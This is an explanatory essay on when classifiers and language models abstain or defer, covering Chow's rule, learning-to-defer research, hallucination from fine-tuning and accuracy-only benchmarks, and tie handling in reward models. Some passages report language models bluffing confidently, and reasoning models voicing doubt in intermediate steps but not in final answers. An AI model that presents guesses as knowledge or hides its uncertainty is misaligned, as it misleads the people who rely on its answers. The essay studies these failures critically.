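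*Abstaining machine learning* (Schuster, 2025), a philosophical study of classifiers that can abstain, observes that examples that are hard for an algorithm are often easy for a human expert, and the reverse. The right policy therefore depends on whether people can decide and on whether there is evidence, such as the results of later tests, that the model is right about similar inputs. A high predicted probability is not enough, because the model may have learnt it from people's guesses.

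| | The model has good grounds | The model lacks good grounds |
|---|---|---|
| **People can decide** | Answer | Defer to a person |
| **People can't decide** | Answer, and show the evidence | Abstain, then look for more information, a better question or a default |

When both people and the model can decide a case, an answer from the model saves people work, and they can still check a sample of its answers. When only people can decide, deferring to them gets the case decided, whereas abstaining alone would leave it undecided. When only the model can decide, the output "people can't tell" would be accurate but would withhold a useful answer. When neither can decide, an answer would be a guess that nobody could recognise as one.

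In the example of the 1,000 chest scans, radiologists couldn't decide about 200, and 120 of those patients turned out to have the disease. Suppose a model trained on the follow-up results can divide the 200 into 100 scans with a 90% chance of disease and 100 with a 30% chance. The 90% chance is a good reason to label the first group positive, although the radiologists could not. A model trained only on the radiologists' firm readings might produce the same probabilities, but nobody would have tested them on scans the radiologists couldn't decide about.

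Predicting human abstention is the best policy when "can't tell" is the right answer. If a comment has two equally natural readings, one of them offensive, a classifier that outputs "people find this undecidable" has described the comment correctly. This output is also a useful warning next to a probability, because readers can then see which row of the table applies.

### Chow's rule

A classifier that may abstain needs a rule for when to do so. The standard one goes back to C. K. Chow, who was working on character recognition in the 1950s. Let a right answer cost 0, a wrong answer 1 and an abstention c. If the most probable label has probability p, the expected cost of answering is

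p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, a correct answer has none and abstaining has a penalty of c, then a classifier whose answer has probability p of being correct has an expected penalty of 1 − p for answering. It should answer only if this is no greater than c, which means p ≥ 1 − c. If c is 0.2, p must be at least 0.8.

Under this rule, the classifier answers "disease" for the 100 undecided scans with a 90% probability of disease. It abstains on the other 100, which have a 30% probability of disease, because their most likely label, "no disease", has a probability of only 0.7. The expected loss is 10 from errors plus 20 from abstentions (100 at 0.2 each), or 30. Answering every scan would give an expected loss of 10 + 30 = 40, as would abstaining on all 200.

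With two labels, p is never below 0.5, so a classifier with c at 0.5 or higher never abstains. With m labels, the corresponding limit is (m − 1)/m. Different errors may also have different penalties. Suppose the penalty is 1 for missing a disease, 0.25 for a false alarm and 0.1 for abstaining. If the probability of disease is d, the expected penalty is d for answering "no disease" and 0.25(1 − d) for answering "disease". The classifier should then answer "no disease" when d is at most 0.1, answer "disease" when d is at least 0.6, and abstain in between.

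The derivation treats p as the real chance of being right, so the model has to be calibrated. Among inputs to which it gives a probability of 0.8, for example, the label should be right 80% of the time. If a model gives 0.9 to a group of inputs but is right about only 70% of them, the rule makes it answer with an average loss of 0.3, when abstaining would have meant a loss of 0.2. Developers can usually check calibration only on inputs with known labels. If they dropped the undecided scans from the data, they have no evidence that the model is calibrated on the inputs for which they most need the rule.

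### When there is no correct label

Chow's rule also assumes that an answer can be wrong. Suppose that 30% of raters would accept only "not toxic" for a comment, 10% only "toxic" and 60% either label. If raters must pick one label and those who would accept either one split evenly, 60% pick "not toxic". A calibrated model therefore gives that label a probability of 0.6. With c at 0.2, the rule makes the model abstain, even though 90% of the raters would accept "not toxic".

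Developers can fix the rule in this case by counting an answer as an error only when a rater would reject it. "Not toxic" then has an expected loss of 0.1, so the classifier should answer. This requires data on all the answers each rater would accept, which most datasets lack.

The repair does not help if the category is so vague that neither label is justified. If the labelling instructions warned against removing too much, 95% of raters might choose "not toxic" for a borderline comment. The model would then give "not toxic" a probability of 0.95 and answer, but that figure would reflect the warning as much as the comment. The rule can therefore make the model abstain when any answer would be acceptable, or answer when none is justified. In both cases, 1 − p is the chance of disagreeing with a recorded label, and someone has to decide separately whether that disagreement is a mistake.

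### Does an abstaining classifier suspend judgement?

Developers can build abstention into a classifier in different ways, and Schuster asks which comes closest to what philosophers call suspending judgement. On the usual view, belief, disbelief and suspension are three attitudes to the same question. Someone who suspends judgement on whether a tumour is malignant has considered the question and settled on neither answer.

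In what Schuster calls an attached system, one part of the program picks a label and another decides whether to release it, typically by comparing the label's probability with a threshold. Schuster argues that this is not suspension, because the program has already answered "Is the tumour malignant?" and the abstention answers a different question, whether that first answer is certain enough.

In a merged system, abstention is one of the model's possible outputs. Developers can train such a system with or without examples labelled "abstain". If they include these examples, the model learns abstention the same way it learns any other class. Schuster compares this to the attitude of someone who concludes that a question has no determinate answer. It is doubtful whether this counts as suspending judgement, since "indeterminate" is then itself one of the answers.

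Without such labels, developers change the loss, setting it to 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one and, say, 0.2 for an abstention. The model then learns to abstain when doing so has a lower expected loss than guessing. Schuster considers this design the closest to suspending judgement, because the model opts out of the listed answers without treating "abstain" as the true one. Some philosophers hold that suspending judgement involves a higher-order view of one's own evidence, such as the belief that one can't yet tell. Schuster sees a parallel in how this system weighs the listed answers against opting out.

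An attached system also checks its own certainty, which looks at least as much like a higher-order view. Schuster replies that such a system has no indecision to reflect on, because it has already selected a label, and that its checking part is arguably a separate system. The first reply depends heavily on the order of the steps. A predictor that gives two labels 0.51 and 0.49 barely favours one of them, and a programmer could apply the threshold before selecting a label without changing any output. In the ideal case, the two designs behave identically, since minimising a loss with an abstention penalty of 0.2 leads to Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.8.

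The penalty for abstaining, c, also weakens the comparison with human suspension of judgement. If a developer lowers c from 0.2 to 0.05, the classifier begins to abstain on inputs whose most likely label has a probability of 0.9, although the evidence has not changed. On the evidence-based view that Schuster quotes, a person should suspend judgement when the evidence supports neither side, whatever the consequences of an error. Abstention that depends on a penalty looks more like declining to commit oneself in public than like suspending judgement.

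Schuster's distinction is still useful for choosing a design. If an input lacks information, a correct label exists, and an option to abstain with a penalty fits. If the category is vague or several labels are acceptable, "no single label" may be the correct answer, and it fits better to make that a separate class learnt from labelled examples.

A merged system can also learn which features of an input should make it abstain. Schuster describes an experiment by Thulasidasan and colleagues in which a tenth of the training images had random labels and a visible smudge. The network learned to abstain on smudged images although no example was labelled "abstain", and a heat map showed that it was responding to the smudge. When the researchers instead randomised the labels of all the monkey pictures, the network learned to abstain on images with typical monkey features. A model trained on forced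 choices could presumably learn to abstain in the same way where people's guesses are scattered, but not where they all guess alike.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every abstention, regardless of what happens to the case next. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) argued that the decision to abstain should depend on who receives the case. In its example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, so a rule based on the model's uncertainty would pass those patients to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the patients would be better off with the model's answer. The paper's alternative, learning to defer, trains the model to reduce the errors of the model and the person together. It gives the same result as ordinary abstention only if the person's expected loss is the same for every case.

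Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule for this problem. For a given input, let p be the probability of the model's most probable label and a the probability that the expert is right. The system should defer when a ≥ p. If consulting the expert costs c, deferral has an expected cost of (1 − a) + c, so the condition becomes

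a − c ≥ p

If the expert is always right, a is 1 and the threshold is again 1 − c, so Chow's rule suits a system that sends its difficult cases to such an expert.

To train a system that can defer to an expert, developers need each example's true label and the expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the labels the model can choose. Their loss rewards the model for giving a high share to the true label and, on examples the expert got right, to "defer" as well. If the expert is right with probability a, then with unlimited data and a flexible model, a label with probability η gets a share of η/(1 + a) and "defer" gets a/(1 + a). Suppose two labels have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the expert is right 80% of the time, the labels get 0.39 and 0.17 and "defer" gets 0.44, so the system defers. If the expert is right only 60% of the time, the labels get 0.44 and 0.19 and "defer"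 gets 0.38, so the system answers with the first label.

Deferring to an expert does not improve accuracy when the expert is as uncertain as the model. An expert who can only guess between two labels is right half the time, and a calibrated model's most probable label is right at least that often. If the model's probabilities are correct, even a skilled expert who sees only what the model sees cannot be right more often than that label. An expert can do better only with further information, such as the patient's history, or with knowledge that the model failed to learn. Without either, deferral adds the cost of the consultation and replaces a visible doubt with a human answer that looks authoritative.

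### Tired, busy and unsure experts

Research on deferral has since moved towards more realistic assumptions about experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) develops theory for choosing between several experts with different costs, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers experts whose availability and skills change over time.

People can also become less accurate as they tire. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and defers to the expert less when accuracy drops. On chest X-rays from CheXpert, the model and expert together reached an average AUROC of 0.836 with this system,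 compared with 0.792 with one that took no account of time.

That test used a simulated expert. Mou and colleagues took the pattern of fatigue from a study of trainee radiologists and exaggerated it to make the methods easier to tell apart. They also excluded every finding labelled "uncertain", so the result gives no information about routing cases that radiologists could not decide. The expert in their model must choose one of the listed labels, so it cannot respond to a deferred case by saying that it can't decide either.

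In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study a system in which a language model answers some questions and others join a queue for expert review. As under Chow's rule, the system compares the expected loss from an error with the loss from deferral, but here the loss from deferral rises as the queue grows. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0.2 for one more referral, the system defers any question on which the model's accuracy is below 0.8. If a long queue raises the loss from deferral to 0.4, the threshold falls to 0.6, and the model answers a question on which its accuracy is 0.7 that would have gone to an expert when the queue was shorter.

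Saketos and colleagues assume that experts always give the correct answer. This suits their tests on mathematics problems and medical exam questions, but it rules out items that people cannot decide.

An expert's doubt can also affect how well the whole system performs. *How sure is sure?* (Collins, 2023) reports experiments on models that use human feedback. For photographs of birds, participants judged features such as whether a bird was red or orange, and stated how certain they were. For digits and chest X-rays, the researchers simulated the uncertainty. Training on uncertain labels made the systems better at handling uncertain feedback, but overall performance still dropped when the feedback came from people. These results are a reason for a system that defers to ask the person how sure they are, and to treat a hesitant answer differently from a firm one.

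### More information, a better question or a default

If neither the model nor the available people can decide, the next step depends on why they can't. When the input lacks information, someone can try to obtain it. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) gives the example of a general practitioner who lacks the equipment to diagnose unusual symptoms and refers the patient to a specialist or hospital. The referral is worthwhile because the specialist or hospital can run tests that the GP can't. By the earlier argument, sending the same notes to a second GP who is no better informed would achieve little.

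Comparing average penalties can show whether a test is worth running. Suppose that disease and no disease are equally likely, and that the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.2 for abstaining and 0.05 for running a further test. The test is right 90% of the time, whether or not the patient is ill. Testing and following the result gives an average penalty of 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15, compared with 0.2 for abstaining and 0.5 for guessing.

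More information doesn't help when a category is vague. Recounting a village's nine shops won't settle whether it has "many", but a better question may help, such as whether it has at least five. For a comment with two readings, a moderator could ask whether it would be offensive if meant literally, and whether it would be offensive if meant as a joke. The new question has to match the decision someone needs to make, because changing the question can change the outcome, as Balagopalan and colleagues found with factual and normative questions.

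Madras and colleagues point out that someone usually has to decide every case eventually, whether or not the model abstains. When a decision can't wait, a stated default lets people act without claiming to know the label. For example, a website may leave a comment up unless there is a clear case for removal, and a clinic may schedule another scan when a nodule is indeterminate. The default should depend on who would be harmed by a mistake, and the people affected should be able to find out that their case was decided by default.

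The records also need to keep defaults separate from judgements. If a website stores "left up by default" as "not toxic", the record no longer shows the doubt, just as when an abstention is counted as a no.

### How people respond to an abstaining system

*Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) used a simulated assistant for a labelling task to test whether people lose confidence in a system that often declines to answer. Participants read phrases that shoppers had written about a laptop or a jacket they wanted, and judged which product each phrase described. The researchers knew the right answers because they had recorded which product each shopper was describing.

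They first asked 30 crowd workers to label the phrases, with "don't know / unsure" as an option. They selected 20 phrases that every worker labelled correctly and the ten with the highest shares of "don't know" answers. One of the ten was "quality is most important to me no matter what brand", which 63% of the workers were unsure about.

The main study recruited 120 people, of whom 108 passed the attention checks. All saw correct suggestions for the clear phrases. For the ambiguous ones, one group saw correct suggestions, another saw none because the assistant abstained, and a third saw wrong ones. Everyone then rated the assistant on scales from 1 to 7.

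| Assistant's behaviour on ambiguous phrases | Participants' accuracy on those phrases | Performance | Competence | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestion | 76% | 6.00 | 5.75 | 5.78 |
| No suggestion | 69% | 5.89 | 5.58 | 5.72 |
| Wrong suggestion | 42% | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.88 |

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points compared with no suggestion (p < 0.001). Correct ones raised it by 7 points, which was not significant (p = 0.078). Yet 56% of the participants who saw wrong suggestions said the assistant had not influenced them.

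These figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate suggestions must be to beat abstention. If a fraction s of the suggestions on ambiguous phrases is correct, people's accuracy will be 42 + 34s per cent. This matches the 69% they achieve working alone when s is about 0.79. An assistant that is right about 70% of the ambiguous phrases would therefore lower people's accuracy, even though it is slightly more accurate than they are alone. The estimate assumes that people would respond to a mixture of right and wrong suggestions as they did in the study to a consistent run of one kind.

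None of the ratings differed significantly between the groups, and Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that abstention need not damage a system's credibility. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because with about 36 people in each group, the study could have missed a drop of half a point. People also rated the assistant that was wrong about every ambiguous phrase as highly as the other two, so the ratings may not reflect how an assistant treats such phrases. The abstaining assistant was right about every clear phrase and abstained only where people found the task hard, which no real classifier does.

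Each phrase had a recorded answer, and people without help got 69% right, so the phrases were not strictly undecidable either. If neither label had been correct, a suggestion could not have improved anyone's accuracy, but it might have pushed people towards the same arbitrary answer.

### Extra work and hidden errors

A common objection is that abstention lets developers claim high accuracy while other people do the difficult work. Mozannar and Sontag showed how much this can matter by testing deferral on the CIFAR-10H photographs, with an expert simulated from real people's answers. The expert alone labelled 95.2% of the images correctly. The table compares their main method with one that trains the classifier separately, then defers based on confidence.

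| | Mozannar and Sontag's method | Confidence-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on images the classifier answered | 99.2% | 96.1% |
| Share of images passed to the expert | 48% | 21% |
| Accuracy of classifier and expert together | 96.3% | 95.1% |

A developer who reported only the 99.2% accuracy would leave out that a person had to label almost half the images. Per 1,000 images, the method that reached 99.2% makes about 12 fewer errors than the confidence-based method but sends the expert about 278 more images, or 23 extra reviews for each error avoided. Those reviews may be worthwhile for cancer scans but not for holiday photographs. The confidence-based method is no more accurate than the expert alone, but the expert has to label only a fifth of the images.

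The objection is therefore a good reason to publish the share of cases a classifier answers, its accuracy on those cases, the accuracy of the whole system and the amount of work left to people, but a weaker reason to make the classifier answer everything. Balsubramani describes a basic trade-off between abstaining rarely and making few errors, because a classifier tends to abstain on the inputs it would often get wrong. Those inputs are still hard when the classifier is forced to answer, and someone may have to find and correct its errors later.

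Averages can still hide unfair differences in errors between groups. In another experiment, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who labelled tweets as hateful, offensive or neither, with equal accuracy whether or not the tweets were in African-American English. They compared how often harmless tweets were flagged in each group. The gap between the groups was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the expert, but 0.449 for the two together when the system deferred according to confidence. Their own method did not reduce the gap significantly. A fair expert doesn't guarantee a fair combined system, so developers need to measure errors and deferrals separately for each group.

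Deferral can also hide errors from developers. In the system Saketos and colleagues study, an expert supplies the correct answer only for deferred questions. If the first few reviews happen to make the model look accurate at some confidence level, the system may stop deferring questions at that level and never collect the evidence that would correct the accuracy estimate. Their method reduces this risk by using a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy, so the system keeps deferring until it has enough reviews. A simpler safeguard is to have people check a random sample of the answers the classifier was confident enough to give. When people can't judge an answer, the check needs other evidence, such as a later test result.

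## What do language models learn from people's "don't know" answers and tied preferences?

When a radiologist writes "can't tell" about a blurred scan, a classifier can learn that answer as a fact about the input, because the scan itself is unclear and a colleague would probably write the same. It can't do this when someone answers "I don't know" to a question about the capital of Toledo District in Belize. That answer describes only the person's own memory, so whether it is right depends on who is answering.

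Language models learn to answer questions partly by copying people. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge body of text (pretraining). They then fine-tune it, often on demonstrations, which are questions or instructions paired with answers that people wrote. Both stages usually minimise log loss, so the model learns to give each answer, including "I don't know", about as often as the writers did.

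### Copying someone who knows different things

Say that a model knows a fact if it can produce the right answer when prompted. A labeller who writes a demonstration can't see what the model knows, so there are four possible combinations:

| | The model knows the answer | The model doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| **The labeller writes the answer** | It learns to use what it knows | It learns to make claims without grounds |
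| **The labeller writes "I don't know"** | It learns to withhold what it knows | It learns to admit ignorance |

An honest and accurate demonstration can therefore teach a model a bad habit. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, popularised this argument in a lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023, available as the Berkeley News podcast *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. The Decoder reports his example, a question asking for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. If the answer, "Solo", was not in the pretraining text, a demonstration that gives it teaches the model to answer without having the information. Goldberg (2023) set out the argument at greater length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* and added the opposite case, in which a model trained to copy another's answers may learn to abstain on questions it could have answered.

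Gao (2021) made this argument before Schulman, and *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* describes the mismatch in both directions. Suppose a receptionist who can see the calendar always tells callers which weekday their appointment is on, and a model that can't see the calendar is trained on these calls. If appointments fall evenly on five days, the model's log loss is lowest when it gives each day a probability of 0.2 and "I don't know" a probability of zero, because the receptionist never said that. It will name a day as firmly as the receptionist did and be right one time in five. According to Gao, the model in effect guesses the missing information and then acts as if it had observed it, and nothing in the output shows that this has happened. In the other direction, a model that has more information than the person it copies will output requests for information it doesn't need, then ignore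 the answers. Gao considers this less dangerous, although it can make a model look less capable than it is.

Schulman's remedy starts with demonstrations, which can show a model how to express doubt. They can't teach it when to do so, because the labeller doesn't know what the model knows. Reinforcement learning, which scores answers the model writes itself, can teach this. Goldberg suggests a high score for a right answer, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer.

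Some readers of Goldberg's post were unconvinced. One pointed out that in OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an earlier chatbot, models trained only on demonstrations made up fewer facts than models that also had reinforcement learning. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model. Others asked why a model that sees "Solo" in training wouldn't just learn that the film has that name. Experiments can test at least this last objection.

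### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

The main test comes from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* ("Hallucination" is the usual term for a plausible falsehood from a language model.) They asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They asked each question using ten different prompts, and for each prompt they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, as was the case for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

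The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the point of best performance, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had dropped. A simple equation accounts for most of the variation in test accuracy, in per cent:

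accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned, and u is the share made up of unknown facts it has learned. If the training set is half known and half unknown facts, learning all the known ones adds about 3.7 points and learning all the unknown ones subtracts about 4.2. The same pattern appeared on question types absent from the training set, so learning where an obscure place is could worsen answers about company founders.

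The model did learn the new facts, as the sceptics expected, but its other answers got worse. It is less clear whether Schulman's explanation is right. He argues that a model will bluff on questions it can't answer instead of admitting ignorance, but the most striking loss in the experiment was on questions the model had previously answered correctly every time under all ten prompts. After 50 passes on unknown facts alone, accuracy on those questions was 55.8%, down from 95.6% at the best stopping point. Gekhman and colleagues think the model probably learned to produce answers that don't draw on what it knows. It may also just have forgotten things.

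*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes later work by Sun and colleagues in which a newly learned answer became more probable even in irrelevant contexts. This suggests the damage may come from particular answers turning up in the wrong places rather than from a general habit of bluffing. The same paper describes work by Kang and colleagues that supports Schulman more directly. When their fine-tuned models were given unfamiliar questions, the responses resembled those paired with unfamiliar questions in training.

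If that is right, it should help to label unfamiliar questions "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this on a training set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts. Their percentages work out as follows for 1,000 test questions:

| Label for unknown facts | Length of training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | Best stopping point | 430 | 570 | 0 |
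| "I don't know" | Best stopping point | 363 | 224 | 413 |
| The correct answer | 50 passes | 388 | 612 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 344 | 212 | 444 |

At the best stopping point, relabelling removed 346 wrong answers and 67 right ones. Long training also did less harm, since accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer stayed at 61.8%. But the researchers placed the "I don't know" labels according to what the model knew, which took more than 15 million runs to determine. A labeller who wrote "I don't know" because they didn't know the answer themselves would have put the labels on different questions. The experiment also used only one model and very short answers, so the results may not apply to longer answers, which often mix things the model knows with things it doesn't.

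### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model would produce false statements even if every sentence in its pretraining text were true. They turn the language model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the classifier can't distinguish true dates from false ones unless the text contained them. They prove that the language model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the classifier's error rate.

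For facts without a pattern, this leads to a lower limit based on how many facts appear only once in the training text:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and s is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by N. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for a birthday). δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from calibration. The limit holds with at least 99% probability.

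Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The formula's other terms lower this minimum considerably unless the number of training examples, N, is very large. For a perfectly calibrated model, the minimum error rate is about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with a hundred million.

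The proof allows for "I don't know" answers in the training text, so the writers' honest abstentions don't solve the problem. As in the calendar example, the cause is that people who state a birthday usually know it, and the model copies how often they state one. The limit doesn't apply to every system, though. A program that looks up a few facts in a database and otherwise answers "I don't know" never makes things up, but its probabilities don't match those in ordinary text, so δ is large.

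Fine-tuning could in principle fix this, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but an abstention may still score below a flawed answer. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess can only help, as it does for a crowd worker who gets a bonus for each correct answer. A developer who wants the top score therefore has a reason to make the model always guess.

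Their proposal is to state a confidence target t in the question and take away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then earns more on average than an abstention when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes a scoring rule with a stated confidence target t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is above t, so the model should answer only then. This is Chow's rule with a loss of 1 − t for abstaining. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point when t is 0.5 and 9 points when t is 0.9. When t is 0.75 it should be 3 points, although the paper prints 2.

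In the relabelling experiment, the scoring determines which model ranks higher. At the best stopping point, the PaLM model that always answered got 430 questions right and the one that could abstain got 363, so the model that always answered would rank higher on an ordinary leaderboard. With a target of 0.5, it would score 430 − 570 = −140, and the abstaining model would score 363 − 224 = 139. The abstaining model scores higher at any target above about 0.16.

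In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala calls the 2025 paper "entirely theoretical". The paper shows that developers have an incentive to reward guessing, but not how much hallucination this incentive causes in actual models. The *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), includes an experiment. According to the notes on its code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, the researchers gave four leading models the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, with different instructions about abstaining. Kalai and colleagues call a test an "open rubric" evaluation if the model is told how errors are penalised. This is a better test than counting abstentions, because a model that has only learned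 to write "I don't know" a fixed share of the time won't change its behaviour when the penalty changes.

### Questions nobody could answer

Every question in these experiments had an answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* notes that some real questions don't, because information is unavailable or the wording is ambiguous. "I don't know" is the correct response to those questions for both the labeller and the model, so the mismatch Schulman described can't arise.

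*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on over 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. The questions come from 20 datasets. The researchers chose 17 from a shortlist of 82 found in the literature, and made the other three by deleting the background information from maths and science problems. Some of the unanswerable questions lack a necessary detail, for example how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kg, without the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, are unclear about what the user wants, concern events after the model's training, or have no known answer. A response counted as an abstention if it declined to answer directly, which includes pointing out the problem or answering only in part.

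The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to near zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 405 billion parameters as with 8 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models did better on the answerable problems but were worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, and were worse even in maths and science. They sometimes invented the missing information, and they often expressed doubt in their intermediate steps but not in the final answer. When the researchers allowed one reasoning model more steps, its accuracy rose but its abstention stayed the same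 or got worse. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports something similar and concludes that such models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published versions from several stages of training, to see where the problem arises. Fine-tuning on demonstrations and then on comparisons between answers mostly improved abstention. But on questions with missing background information, abstention fell sharply after the fine-tuning on demonstrations. The researchers suspect that the training data contained few examples of this kind. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check, made abstention worse.

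Schulman and Goldberg hoped that reinforcement learning would teach models when to abstain, but their argument needs a scoring rule that makes a wrong answer worse than no answer, so this finding may not contradict them. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that a clear-cut reward for correct answers may distort how models handle unanswerable questions. The same follows from Kalai and colleagues' argument if abstentions earn nothing in training.

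The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A small language model decided which responses were abstentions. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time on responses from two ordinary models, but it may have been less accurate on the reasoning models' answers. The models tested also date from 2024 and early 2025. Instructions on when to abstain improved the results for both types of model, which suggests that some of the failures came from a default tendency to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that instructions would solve the underlying problem.

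### Ties between two answers

Chatbots also learn from comparisons. A labeller reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and developers train a reward model to predict these choices. They then use its scores in reinforcement learning. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a reward r and assumes that

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

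If p is the probability that A wins, the gap between the rewards is r_A − r_B = ln(p/(1 − p)). This formula has no outcome for a tie, so developers face the same choices as with an abstention. Suppose that in 100 comparisons 30 people choose A, 10 choose B and 60 call it a tie. If the developer drops the ties, p is 30/40 = 0.75 and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. If each tie counts as half a win for each answer, p is (30 + 30)/100 = 0.60 and the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

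That difference can grow during reinforcement learning. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving away from its earlier behaviour, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the chatbot's original odds of giving A rather than B by e^(gap/β). If β is 0.1 and the chatbot originally gave both answers equally often, it will end up giving A about 59,000 times as often as B with the ties dropped, but only 58 times as often with the ties counted as halves, even though most people who compared the answers saw no difference.

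Statisticians worked out models with an explicit tie outcome decades ago. Write a for e^(r_A) and b for e^(r_B). Davidson's model, from 1970, gives A, B and a tie probabilities in the ratio a : b : ν√(ab), where ν sets how common ties are. Rao and Kupper's, from 1967, has A win with probability a/(a + θb) and B with probability b/(b + θa), and the rest are ties. A larger θ means that people need a bigger difference before they choose. Both can match the 100 comparisons exactly:

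| Treatment of the 60 ties | Reward gap | Predicted share of ties |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 1.10 | none |
| Count them as halves | 0.41 | none |
| Davidson (ν = 3.46) | 1.10 | 60% |
| Rao and Kupper (θ = 4.58) | 0.68 | 60% |

A tie model keeps the information that people often saw no difference between two answers, but it doesn't determine how large the gap between their rewards is. With only one pair of answers, Davidson's model gives the same gap as dropping the ties, but when there are many pairs and a single value of the tie parameter ν, frequent ties between two answers pull their rewards together.

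All of this assumes that a tie means the answers are about equally good. A labeller may also choose "tie" because they can't check either of two long proofs. If one of the proofs is completely wrong, counting the tie as half a win for each would make the reward gap between them too small. Dropping the tie is safer, but only if people can judge good and bad proofs equally well.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) distinguished ties from pairs that people couldn't compare. People compared short clips of a simulated robot or a game. If they called two clips equally good, each clip got half the preference. If they said they couldn't compare them, the researchers left the pair out. Later projects have mostly been less careful. WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI system that answered questions using web search, counted ties as halves. Meta's labellers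 for Llama 2 had a single option for "negligibly better" and "unsure", so nobody can tell which of the two a labeller meant. Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless conversations lists one "chosen" and one "rejected" reply for each pair, with no ties.

Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, offers both "tie" and "both are bad". The second option contains information that the Bradley–Terry model can't use. The model's predictions depend only on the difference between two rewards, so it can't distinguish two equally excellent answers from two equally useless ones. A reward model trained only on comparisons can't learn that neither answer was acceptable, or that "I don't know" would have been better than both.

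### Preferences that diverge

As with soft labels, counting a tie as half a vote for each answer makes indifference look like disagreement. If 60 people firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, the reward gap is 0.41, as it was with 30 for A, 10 for B and 60 ties. A chatbot that always gives A will disappoint 40% of people in the first case and 10% in the second.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied comparisons for which several labellers' individual choices were available. They sorted the causes of disagreement into four groups: unclear requests, differences in style, refusals to answer and labelling errors. Most of the disagreement did not come from labelling errors. For example, if a request for a poem about autumn doesn't specify a length, one response may have four lines and the other forty, and people can reasonably prefer either.

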